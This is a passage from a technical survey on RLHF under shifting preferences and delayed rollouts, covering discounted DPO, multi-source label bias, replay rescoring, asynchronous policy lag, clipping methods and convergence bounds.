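‖θ*_2 − θ*_1‖ + ‖θ*_3 − θ*_2‖ + … + ‖θ*_T − θ*_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T

A jump of length 1 uses as much of the budget as ten steps of length 0.1. A change that later reverses counts twice against the budget, even though preferences end where they started.

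The training method, non-stationary DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities take the place of the score gap:

h = β · log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

Ordinary DPO minimises the sum of −log σ(h) over all pairs. The non-stationary version multiplies each pair's loss by γ^(T − t − 1), where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. Labels from the latest period have weight 1, those from the period before have weight γ, and so on. The same weights can be used in an ordinary reward model's loss.

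A smaller γ follows changes faster but leaves less data to learn from. If every period supplies a batch of the same size, the effective sample is the number of equally weighted batches that would give the same random error. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and with a long history it approaches

(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, the effective number of batches is 1.9 / 0.1 = 19, so even a thousand old batches count for no more than 19 equally weighted ones. The discount-weighted average age of the labels, counted back from the newest batch, is γ / (1 − γ), or nine periods.

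Suppose each batch contains 100 judgements of whether a 20-word summary is better than a 50-word one, and the share choosing the 20-word summary rises by 0.5 percentage points each period. When close to half of the readers choose each length, the weighted average has the following errors, in percentage points.

| Discount γ | Effective batches | Random error | Error from lagging behind | Combined error |
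|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares. A discount of about 0.7 works best at this speed of change. If preferences changed a tenth as fast, 0.9 would be better than 0.7, and if they did not change at all, any discounting would waste data. This is consistent with the four-round experiments by Wolf and colleagues, in which keeping every label worked best because the gold model's preferences were fixed.

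### The regret bound and the experiments

Son and colleagues measure regret, the gap in expected reward between the best policy for present preferences and the trained one. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to a normalising constant, they prove that regret is at most of the order of

d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of labels and logarithmic factors are left out. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels, whereas standard results for unchanging preferences need only four times as many. The proof also assumes that every period supplies some labels and that the reference policy covers the relevant features.

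The theorem sets the discount at γ = 1 − √( B_T / (d · T) ), so a team would have to know the variation budget, B_T, in advance. In one of the paper's synthetic tests, eight parameters changed gradually over a third of the run. They moved by about 3.1 in total, for which the formula gives a discount of about 0.94. However, any discount from 0.5 to 0.9 led to much the same final accuracy.

The language-model experiments used Llama-2-7B and simulated changes over 100 periods. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the early pairs and another labelled the later pairs. When the switch came late and the two models disagreed on most pairs, non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO at predicting the new preferences. Giving recent labels more weight explains much of this gain. If the switch comes at period 81, new labels make up 20% of the data, but with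 γ = 0.95 they carry about 65% of the weight.

In another experiment, survey answers moved gradually from those typical of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and about 55% without it. Adding the time period to the prompt barely helped. When preferences did not change, discounting did no visible harm.

These results support discounting when preferences reverse on a large share of the data, but none of the experiments used a real group of people whose preferences changed. They measured accuracy on pairs, not the quality of what the trained models write. On one dataset, the researchers also set γ using the date of the switch, which a team would not know in practice.

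Discounting also assumes that the latest preferences are the right ones. If people had just spent a week reacting angrily to a news story, those reactions would get the most weight, even if people no longer agreed with them a month later. Son and colleagues explicitly adopt the goal of matching the latest preferences, and cite Carroll and colleagues (2024), who list several other possible goals.

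### When the labellers differ

Labels can also change because different people or systems produce them. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that M sources, such as annotators, experts and AI judges, each vote on K comparisons. A source's probability of choosing an option can differ from that of a single, fixed ideal preference, but the differences must total at most ω over the K comparisons.

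They give an algorithm whose total regret grows at most like

√(K / M) + ω

and prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better than the larger of these two terms, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 comparisons, four sources and ω = 50, both terms are 50. Going from four sources to 16 would halve the first term but leave the second unchanged. Treating all the labels as unbiased can be much worse, with regret of the order of ω√K, or 5,000 in this example. The algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons about which its estimate is uncertain, instead of to older ones.

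If a permanent change in preferences shifts a choice probability by 0.3, the variation budget counts the shift once. The deviation budget ω counts a source's deviation on every comparison, so if one source alone shifts by 0.3 and stays there, it uses 0.3 of ω each time, or 3,000 over the run's 10,000 comparisons. The guarantee is therefore useful for sources with occasional or shrinking errors, but weak for a lasting disagreement.

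When older and newer labels conflict, a team has to find out why. Discounting the older ones is right if readers have changed their minds, but if last month's labels came from a careless contractor, it gives the worst data the most weight. The team cannot tell these cases apart by date alone, because new annotators or new instructions can also make newer labels differ from older ones.

Having people judge a fixed set of old pairs again can separate the causes, provided only one thing changes at a time:

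- If the original annotators use the original instructions and reverse their earlier choices, their preferences have probably changed.
- If new annotators disagree with the original ones on the same day and under the same instructions, the difference lies in who is judging.
- If the same annotators change their choices when the instructions change, the instructions are responsible.

Testing whether preferences have changed requires a baseline for annotator noise. If annotators agree with their own choices from a week earlier 80% of the time, 80% agreement after a year is not evidence that their preferences changed. With 400 pairs in each test, a drop of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance. Random mistakes push agreement towards 50% but not below it, so agreement well under 50% suggests a real reversal. A change limited to one topic may not show up in the overall average,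 which is a reason to check topics separately.

### Rescoring stored data

Robotics researchers ran into the problem of outdated scores first, because their algorithms often reuse old experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained simulated robots from comparisons of short clips. Christiano and colleagues had chosen on-policy algorithms, but PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, which stores every step in a replay buffer and learns from it many times. Reusing steps requires far less experience, but the stored rewards go out of date.

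The remedy is to repeat the following steps:

1. Collect new comparisons and update the reward model.
2. Replace the reward of every step in the buffer with the updated model's score.
3. Train the policy and its value network on samples from the buffer, while adding new steps scored by the same model.

According to *B-Pref*, this relabelling stabilises learning. As in PPO, the value network still has to adjust to the new rewards. If the reward for every step rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the algorithm discounts future rewards by 1% per step, the long-run total the network must predict rises from 50 to 60.

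Most RLHF systems for language models score new rollouts, use them for a few updates and throw them away, so they have little to rescore. Rescoring matters when the reward model can change between scoring and use, as with a replay buffer or a long queue. It also matters when a team selects the best answers from several rounds, since the same reward model should score all the candidates.

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a buffer of this kind. It stores each rollout with its reward, its probabilities under the policy that generated it and the step at which it was collected, and it samples older rollouts less often. If the rewards came from a changing reward model, outdated scores would be sampled less often but not corrected. Updating 100,000 sampling priorities takes at most a tenth of a second because it is simple arithmetic,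 but rescoring would require running the reward model on every stored text.

Rescoring only the rollouts drawn for each update takes less compute. If each update uses 512 of the 100,000 rollouts and the reward model changes every 20 updates, this takes 10,240 evaluations per change instead of 100,000. It works less well if the sampling priorities depend on the scores, since the priorities would stay out of date.

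Some stored scores never need replacing, because a correct solution to a maths problem stays correct. In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected solutions that a checker had verified, then mixed them with new rollouts during training. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.9% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 77.0% to 82.2% on AMC 2023. The only problem with such stored solutions is the age of the text, known as policy lag. Rescoring old data doesn't fix policy lag either.

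Rescoring old rollouts can make their scores less accurate if the team has refitted the reward model only to the latest outputs. A team that reuses old rollouts therefore has another reason to keep old comparisons in the reward model's training data.

### What labelling delay adds

Human labels take time to arrive, and the effect depends on where the delay occurs. If summaries wait in a queue before anyone reads them, the summaries get older but the judgements reflect current preferences. When finished labels wait for processing, the judgements get older too.

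In the example with γ = 0.9, the estimate was 4.5 percentage points behind the newest batch. If labels also took four periods to reach the training system, the error would grow to 6.5 points, and no discount could bring it below 2. If delays varied between labels and the system recorded the arrival date instead of the judgement date, a label delayed by four periods would count about 1.5 times as much as it should.

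Work on online learning outside RLHF shows how delay and change combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Delayed Feedback*, analyse a learner that makes repeated decisions while the best decision moves. Feedback about an old decision can arrive late and out of order, and the learner uses it to adjust its current one. For a simpler setting with exact gradients, they cite a bound on total regret of the order of

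√( D · T · (P + 1) )

where D is the average delay, T the number of decisions and P the total distance that the best decision moves, much like a variation budget. With D = 10, T = 1,000 and P = 0, the expression is 100. If P = 3, it doubles to 200, and halving the delay would bring it back to about 141. A given delay therefore costs more when preferences are changing. The analysis assumes convex losses, which language-model training does not have, so these numbers describe a tendency and do not predict the result of a real run.

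Even with immediate feedback, a system lags somewhat behind a changing preference, because it learns about the new preference only after acting on the old one. *PREFER* (2026) simulated a reader of product-review summaries whose interest moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another, and the system's estimates lagged behind the shift. A version that chose its evidence partly at random adapted better than one with a different selection rule, probably because it still sometimes showed the reader material on the new interest.

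## Training on outputs from earlier versions of the policy

Policy lag also affects systems that use each rollout only once, because the policy keeps changing while rollouts are on their way to the trainer.

### Why systems separate generation from learning

A language model writes one token at a time, and answers to reasoning problems range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. A synchronous system finishes a whole batch of answers before training on it, so many machines sit idle while the longest answers finish. Generation and training also run fastest on different software. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that, with a 7-billion-parameter model, a specialised generation library generated text 12 times faster than a popular training library.

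An asynchronous system uses some machines to generate answers continuously and others to update the policy with whatever answers have arrived. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which three quarters of the machines generate answers. Compared with a synchronous version of the same software, the system cut training time from 41.0 to 14.8 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 51.1 to 31.1 hours for a 32-billion-parameter one. Final accuracy differed by only 0.2 percentage points in each case.

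### One rollout from start to finish

In AReaL, a machine that is writing an answer pauses when new policy parameters arrive, reprocesses the text so far and continues with the new version. Suppose the policy's version number rises by one with every update. Version 100 might write the first 400 tokens of a 1,000-token answer, version 101 the next 400 and version 102 the last 200. The finished answer is scored and waits in a pool until the trainer uses it to update version 105.

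Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, split the average lag of an answer's tokens into two parts:

lag = average of (c − v_t) + (j − c)

Here v_t is the policy version that generated token t, c is the trainer's version when the answer was finished, and j is the trainer's version when the answer is used. The first part is the lag from generation, 1.2 updates in this example, and the second is the lag from waiting, 3 updates, for a total of 4.2. Time spent on scoring counts as waiting, so a slow judge adds to the lag.

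Generation lag grows with the length of the answer, and waiting lag depends on how many finished answers are already in the pool. If the trainer uses 144 answers per update and the pool holds 1,152, a new answer waits about eight updates. This wait doesn't speed up training, because the trainer already has all the data it can use.

AReaL controls lag by not starting answers that would be used too late. With batches of 512 and a maximum lag of 4, the system can have started at most 7,680 answers when the trainer is at version 10, enough for the batches up to version 14. A low maximum can leave machines idle again while they wait for a few long answers.

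Li and colleagues' method, PACE, lets generation run ahead of training and discards surplus answers when the pool grows too large. When choosing which to discard, it counts waiting lag in full but discounts generation lag if the updated policy gives the text already written nearly the same probability as before. Discarding the oldest answers first would remove more of the long ones, which accumulate more generation lag and often belong to harder problems.

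With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 41.1% for synchronous training, 36.3% for unfiltered asynchronous training and 41.3% for PACE. Discarding answers by raw age gave 39.2%. In a timing test on six GPUs, each update took about 97 seconds with synchronous training, 26 with unfiltered asynchronous training and 28 with PACE. The accuracy figures are for the checkpoint from each run that scored best on those same benchmarks, so they don't show any later decline.

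### What an old rollout does to the update

The policy gradient assumes that the samples come from the current policy. Suppose the current policy writes answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, but the batch comes from an older version that wrote each half the time. As in the earlier example, A earns 1.0, B earns 0.9 and the baseline is 0.95. Samples from the current policy would give an average gradient of 0.016 towards A, but the older samples give 0.025.

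The correction is an importance weight, the kind of ratio that Ackermann and colleagues applied to old preference labels:

w = π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

Here A's weight is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and B's is 0.4, which brings the average gradient back to 0.016.

As with the label weights, the ratios multiply over tokens. If every token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 1% more probable, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. If every token becomes 1% less probable, it is about 1/23,000. Real changes go in both directions. If each token's probability is equally likely to rise or fall by 1%, most of the changes cancel and the weight typically falls between 0.7 and 1.3.

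Even then, the remaining variation grows with length. With a 1% change per token, the effective sample is about 90% of the batch at 1,000 tokens but 4% at 32,000, the length limit in some reasoning experiments. A 1% change is realistic, since Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured average differences of roughly 0.5% to 2% per token at the end of their runs in *Stale but Stable*.

PPO and GRPO avoid these huge products by weighting each token by its own ratio, which is 1.01 or 0.99 here. This greatly reduces the variance but introduces bias, since it ignores how likely the current policy was to write the preceding text. Clipping reduces the variance further and adds more bias. In the two-answer example, both probabilities have already moved more than 20% in the right direction, so clipping at 20% removes both answers' contributions and the update is zero.

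Lag also makes a shift in the reward model's scores more dangerous. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update when the samples come from the current policy, but it can when they come from an earlier version. Suppose refitting the reward model adds 5 points to the scores of both answers, while an old value network still predicts 0.95. Positive numbers in the table are updates towards A, the better answer.

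| Samples and correction | Update before the shift | Update after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Old, uncorrected | 0.025 | −1.475 |
| Old, with importance weights | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Old, with PPO clipping at 20% | 0 | −0.792 |

After the shift, both answers score much higher than expected. Clipping drops A, whose probability has already risen past the limit, but keeps B, so the policy moves towards B, the worse answer. Reward model drift and policy lag can therefore do more damage together than separately. A group-mean baseline avoids this problem because it moves with the scores.

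### Lag with a learned reward model

Noukhovitch and colleagues were the first to systematically study policy lag in RLHF. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts using a frozen, learned reward model, and evaluated the results with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. To create lag, they generated N batches of summaries at once and then made N updates, so the lag ranged from 0 to N − 1 updates. Each run had 256 updates, so with N = 64 the policy generated summaries in only four rounds.

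For a PPO policy with 410 million parameters, N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results, and larger values lowered the win rate. Runs at every N followed the same curve of win rate against distance from the starting model, but lag slowed their progress along it. A lagging run can therefore look less overoptimised only because the policy has not moved as far.

The loss function strongly affected how well training tolerated lag. PPO was best with fresh data, but both PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance as lag increased. Online DPO, which samples two outputs, ranks them with the reward model and trains on the pair, tolerated lag best and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. Fine-tuning on the better of two outputs did not tolerate lag well, so sampling two outputs does not explain Online DPO's advantage. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the contrast between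 the two outputs helps.

Larger policies also tolerated more lag. With a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, even the result for N = 64 was close to the best. A larger reward model reduced overoptimisation but did not make training more tolerant of lag.

They then tested asynchronous training with a lag of one update. It matched the synchronous win rate on summaries at every policy size and was 25% faster for the largest policy. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot, also trained with a learned reward model, both methods won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On school maths problems, where the reward was an exact match with the correct answer, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% with asynchronous training and 52.2% with synchronous training. The asynchronous run took 129 minutes instead of 218, or 41% less time.

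When training was the bottleneck, sampling four summaries per prompt and using only the best and worst made training 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous version. But the policy ended up further from the starting model at the same win rate, which gives it more opportunity to exploit a learned reward model.

### A separate reference point for clipping

Ordinary PPO clips the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the answer. With old data, this tends to keep the current policy close to an outdated version. If a token's probability has risen from 10% to 13% since the answer was generated, its ratio is already 1.3 when the update starts. A 20% limit then prevents a good answer from raising the probability further, though a bad answer can still lower it.

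Fu and colleagues use a method from earlier work on games that separates the two jobs of the old policy. The policy that wrote the answer, π_old, is still used for the importance weight, but clipping is centred on a recent policy, π_prox:

( π_prox / π_old ) · min( u · Adv, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Adv ), with u = π_θ / π_prox

Adv is the token's advantage, and AReaL sets π_prox to the policy at the start of each training step. The token at 13% can now rise to 15.6% before clipping stops it. In the two-answer example, u starts at 1, so the first update is again 0.016, whether or not the rewards have shifted.

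Fu and colleagues compared the two forms of clipping on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using automatic checks of its answers to maths problems as the reward. The figures are accuracy (%) on the AIME 2024 competition problems. The model scored 29.3% on these problems before training.

| Maximum lag | Clipping around the old policy | Clipping around a recent policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
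| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| Unlimited | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The separate reference point made a lag of up to 8 nearly harmless, but unlimited lag still lowered performance by about five points. Each figure comes from a single run, and a maximum lag of 4 is unlikely to be inherently worse than 16, so the 23.3% probably reflects a run that went badly.

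Computing π_prox requires running the model over every answer again. *A-3PO* (Li, Wu and Shen, 2026) replaces this step with an estimate between the old and current policies. This raises the ratio used for clipping to the power of 1/lag. At a lag of 8, a ratio of 1.3 becomes 1.03, so clipping becomes looser as the data gets older. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.623 on held-out maths problems, compared with 0.627 for the exact method, and training took 14.5 hours instead of 16.1.

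Synchronous training scored only 0.443 in the same comparison, but with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all three methods scored between 0.791 and 0.797. Old data has no obvious advantage that would explain an 18-point gain, so the synchronous run may have been a weak baseline.

### Updates that keep pointing in the same direction

Importance weights correct each batch separately, but lag also affects how successive updates combine. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between consecutive gradients, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. The similarity stayed near 0 in synchronous training but swung widely and reached large values with lag.

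The likely reason is that the trainer keeps receiving answers written before its recent updates took effect, so it repeats a correction it has already made. Sixteen equally long updates in the same direction move the policy sixteen times the length of one update, compared with four times if the updates are at right angles to one another.

When GRPO was used to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems with automatically checked answers, training collapsed at around step 220 with a lag of 8, step 150 with a lag of 16 and step 130 with a lag of 32. The similarity rose about 40 steps before the collapse at lag 8 and 70 steps before it at lag 16, so it could serve as an early warning.

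The proposed remedy, gradient alignment control (GAC), shrinks the part of each gradient that lies along the previous one when the two are too similar. If their similarity exceeds a second threshold, GAC skips the update. The table shows average accuracy (%) on seven maths benchmarks at a lag of 16.

| Policy | Synchronous GRPO | GRPO with lag | Best other method with lag | GAC with lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
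| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24.9 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 38.9 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 54.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53.8 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 53.7 |

GAC recovered almost all the lost accuracy for every policy. This supports the idea that aligned gradients contribute to the collapse, but GAC also makes some updates smaller and skips others, which could stabilise training by itself.

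### Clipping that depends on the observed mismatch

Yang and colleagues point out that a rollout can differ from the current policy even without lag, because the generation and training software may compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, because the two programs may choose different sub-networks for the same token. A token's log-ratio is therefore the sum of two differences, one caused by policy updates and the other by software.

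Their method, SAT, adjusts clipping to this total mismatch instead of the nominal lag. It finds the value q that 90% of the tokens in a batch stay below, measured by the absolute size of the log-ratio. For a token with a larger log-ratio of size u, it multiplies the clipping limit on that side by

1 / ( 1 + (u/q)² )

If q is 0.02 and a token has a log-ratio of 0.06, the factor is 0.1, so a 20% limit becomes 2%. The token's ratio of 1.06 already exceeds that limit, so SAT blocks any further increase, which ordinary clipping would have allowed. Most tokens keep the usual limit, and SAT doesn't affect updates that reduce the mismatch.

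The experiments trained a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using a rule-based answer checker. At a lag of 8, plain GRPO and GSPO, a variant with one averaged ratio per answer, both collapsed after more than 400 steps. The best results came from combining SAT with GSPO and a technique that reuses the generator's choice of sub-networks during training. This combination scored 35.8% on AIME 2024 at a lag of 1 and 34.8% at a lag of 8, compared with 34.0% and 33.1% without SAT. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so SAT added the equivalent of about half a problem. Plain GSPO scored 31.5% at a lag of 8, and much of the improvement over it came from making the generation and training programs agree.

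### Training without importance weights

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid importance weights entirely. Their method, GGPO, relies on a property of the optimal policy for a reward with a KL penalty: every answer to the same prompt has the same adjusted reward,

r(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy wrote A 73% of the time and B 27%, starting from 50% each. Both answers then have an adjusted reward of 0.962. We can check whether adjusted rewards are equal using any group of answers, whichever version of the policy wrote them, so GGPO trains the policy to remove the differences between them. The data must still include the kinds of answers the current policy writes.

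Zhang and Zhang report that accuracy held up as the number of updates per collection of rollouts increased from 8 to 128, while GRPO's declined. The rewards came from automatic checks of maths answers. The result also depends on regularly replacing the reference policy with the current one, which gave an average accuracy of 46.6%, compared with 33.0% for a fixed reference.

Replacing the reference weakens the KL penalty over the whole run. If every round reaches its optimum, T rounds with weight β give the same result as one round with weight β/T. The weaker penalty is acceptable when the reward comes from checking whether answers are correct, but with a learned reward model it would also give the policy more freedom to exploit the reward model's errors.

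### Why the results disagree

| Study | Reward | Policy parameters | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, summaries | Learned, frozen | 410 million to 2.8 billion | 0 to 63 | Online DPO tolerated lag best |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, chatbot | Learned, frozen | 8 billion | 1 | Matched synchronous training |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, maths | Automatic check | 1 billion | 1 | Matched synchronous training |
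| Fu and colleagues, clipping comparison | Automatic check | 1.5 billion | At most 1 to unlimited | Small loss up to 8 with separate reference point |
| Li and colleagues (PACE) | Automatic check, with a length penalty | 4 to 30 billion | Varied within each run | Filtering recovered the lost accuracy |
| Li and colleagues (A-3PO) | Automatic check | 1.5 and 8 billion | Varied within each run | Matched or beat synchronous training |
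| Xu and colleagues | Automatic check | 1.7 to 8 billion | 4 to 32 | GRPO became unstable; GAC nearly matched synchronous training |
| Yang and colleagues | Automatic check | 30 billion | 1 and 8 | Plain GRPO and GSPO collapsed at 8 |
| Zhang and Zhang | Automatic check | Two sizes | 8 to 128 updates per collection | GGPO held up; GRPO declined |

A "lag of 8" means different things in these studies. For Xu and colleagues, every batch is eight updates old. For Fu and colleagues, eight is the maximum lag, measured in training steps that each contain several smaller updates. When Noukhovitch and colleagues generate eight batches at once, the average lag is only 3.5 updates.

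The number of updates is also a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. The A-3PO experiments used a learning rate 8.5 times as high as the PACE and SAT experiments did, so the same lag could mean a much larger change. Small differences per token also add up over an answer of thousands of tokens, but have much less effect on a short summary.

A study can miss a collapse if training stops too early. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the run with a lag of 8 looked stable for about 220 steps, whereas AReaL's 32-billion-parameter model trained for only 60 steps. Reporting only the best checkpoint can also hide a collapse. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, accuracy peaked at about 34% and then fell to 14%.

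Only the summary and chatbot experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues used a learned reward model, and it never changed. The other experiments used automatic checks, which give the same result for an answer regardless of its age. These studies therefore measure policy lag, not reward model drift, and none tests the combination that reversed the update in the two-answer example.

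## Convergence guarantees under delay and a moving reward

Unlike an experiment, a convergence theorem covers every run that meets its conditions. Mathematicians have studied delayed updates since the 1970s, mostly for fixed objectives. Their results therefore apply more directly to policy lag than to reward model drift, but a short derivation extends them to both.

### Delayed gradients of a fixed objective

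Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) improves a model in small steps, each along a gradient estimated from a sample of data. In the asynchronous version, several workers copy the current parameters from a central server, compute gradients and send them back to the server, which applies each gradient when it arrives. If the server has made τ other updates since the worker copied the parameters, the gradient has a delay of τ.

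Lian, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Asynchronous Parallel Stochastic Gradient for Nonconvex Optimization*, proved the standard result for objectives with many peaks and valleys, such as those of neural networks. They assume that:

- the gradient estimates are correct on average for the parameters that the worker copied, with a variance of at most σ²;
- the objective is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two sets of parameters;
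- the samples are independent, and no delay exceeds τ_max.

With one sample per update, a constant step size η must satisfy

L · η + 2 · ( L · τ_max · η )² ≤ 1

If L is 1, a maximum delay of 8 limits η to about 0.085, whereas without delay the limit is 1. Let D be the gap between the starting value of the objective and the best possible value. For a suitable η, the average squared length of the gradient over T updates is then at most

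4σ · √( L · D / T )

provided that T is at least 4 · L · D · (τ_max + 1)² / σ². With L = D = σ = 1 and a maximum delay of 8, this takes 324 updates. The delay does not appear in the bound itself, which is 0.004 after a million updates.

Delay matters little when steps are small because the parameters move less while a gradient is in transit. Halving the step size η halves the gradient error caused by delay, which reduces the squared error to a quarter, but it only halves the effect of sampling noise. With small enough steps, sampling noise, which is present even without delay, is the larger problem.

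Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step, instead of plain SGD. *Parallel and distributed asynchronous adaptive stochastic gradient methods* (2020) proves that AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, keeps its convergence guarantee when delays are bounded. Extra workers give nearly their full benefit only if the delay grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of updates. Lian and colleagues' limit for SGD grows with the square root. For 10,000 updates these roots are 10 and 100, though the constants in the theorems also affect the limits.

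### Rare long delays

A single worker that stalls once can make the maximum delay enormous, so the maximum can be misleading. Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2022), in *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning*, replace much of the dependence on the maximum delay with dependence on the average delay, τ_avg. The table gives the number of updates needed, up to constants, to bring the average squared gradient down to ε. The example uses σ² = 1, ε = 0.01, an average delay of 8 and a maximum delay of 10,000.

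| Method of analysis | Updates needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier bound, constant steps | σ²/ε² + τ_max/ε | 1,010,000 |
| New bound, constant steps | σ²/ε² + √(τ_avg · τ_max)/ε | 38,000 |
| New bound, steps adapted to delay | σ²/ε² + τ_avg/ε | 10,800 |

The first two rows describe the same algorithm, so the improvement comes entirely from a better proof. In the third row, the server uses the normal step for gradients whose delay is at most the number of active workers, and shrinks or discards the rest. Since delays cannot be negative, at most half of the gradients can have a delay of more than twice the average, so discarding those leaves at least half.

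Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays*, reach a similar result that depends on the number of workers instead of the delays. In their example, one machine computes a gradient in a microsecond and another takes a second. The slow machine's gradients are a million updates old, but 99.9999% of the updates use fresh ones. The proof compares the real parameters with an imaginary sequence in which every gradient takes effect as soon as its computation starts. The two sequences differ only by the gradients still in progress, and with M workers there are always M − 1 of these, however old they are.

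These improvements help less in a language-model pipeline where finished answers wait in a queue. If nearly every answer waits for eight updates, the average delay is about the same as the maximum. Discarding old gradients can also do harm. Koloskova and colleagues warn that when workers hold different data, taking smaller steps for delayed gradients favours the faster workers, and training converges to the wrong objective. In RLHF, the slow rollouts tend to be the long answers, so the same rule would favour short ones.

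### A bound for a changing objective

Let J_t be the objective at update t, for example the current reward model's average score minus the KL penalty. The update is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + η · g_t, with g_t = ∇J_t(θ_t) + b_t + noise

where b_t is the gradient bias, and the noise averages zero and has variance at most σ². If J_t is L-smooth, an update improves it by at least

J_t(θ_(t+1)) − J_t(θ_t) ≥ η · ∇J_t(θ_t) · g_t − (L·η²/2) · ‖g_t‖²

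Averaging over the noise, and assuming that η is at most 1/L, gives

average improvement ≥ (η/2) · ‖∇J_t(θ_t)‖² − (η/2) · ‖b_t‖² − (L·η²/2) · σ²

A large gradient therefore produces a large improvement unless bias or noise cancels it. If the objective never changed, the improvements could add up to at most D, the distance from the starting value to the best one. When the objective changes, the current policy's value can drop without any change in the policy, and training can then gain the same ground again. Let V be the sum, over the run, of the largest change in the objective at each update:

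V = Σ_t max_θ | J_(t+1)(θ) − J_t(θ) |

The improvements now add up to at most D + V, where D is measured to the highest value that any J_t can reach. Adding up the inequality over T updates and rearranging gives

average ‖∇J_t(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2(D + V)/(ηT) + average ‖b_t‖² + L·η·σ²

A sudden change in the objective adds as much to V as a gradual change of the same total size. For example, a refit every 1,000 updates that changes the objective by 0.01 adds as much as a change of 0.00001 at every update, although the gradient may be large just after each refit. Adding a constant to every answer's score for a prompt does not affect the gradient, so the constant can be excluded from V.

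V is pessimistic because it takes the maximum over all policies, while the proof needs only the change in the objective at the current policy. A team can estimate that change by scoring a batch of the policy's outputs with the old and new reward models, provided both use the same zero point, such as the average score of the starting model's outputs.

Delay contributes to the bias. Suppose the update uses the gradient from τ updates ago, and no g_t is longer than G. The policy has moved by at most η · τ · G since then, so smoothness limits the bias:

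‖b_t‖ ≤ L · η · τ · G

The bias in the two-answer example is within this bound. The policy went from writing A 50% of the time to 80%, which raised the log-odds by 1.39. The old gradient was 0.025 and the current one is 0.016, so the bias is 0.009. With a reward difference of 0.1, L is about 0.0096, so the bound is 0.0096 × 1.39 ≈ 0.013.

How reward error enters the convergence bound depends on what J_t represents. If J_t is the objective defined by the current reward model, refits count toward V, and the bound does not measure whether the scores are right. If J_t is the target reward minus the KL penalty, V counts only changes in what people want, and the reward model's errors become part of the bias b_t. Replacing Δ with the reward error in the bound on how a score change alters the gradient gives a limit on this bias. Smaller steps do not reduce it. If reward error contributes a bias of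 length 0.1, the convergence bound stays above 0.01 even with fresh rollouts, tiny steps and unlimited training.

### Why drift favours larger steps and delay smaller ones

Suppose L = G = σ² = 1, the delay is 8 updates, the objective changes by 0.00001 per update and there is no reward error. In a long run, the term with D becomes negligible, which leaves

0.00002/η + 64η² + η

| Step size η | From drift | From delay | From noise | Total |
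|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.021 |
| 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.1600 | 0.0500 | 0.210 |

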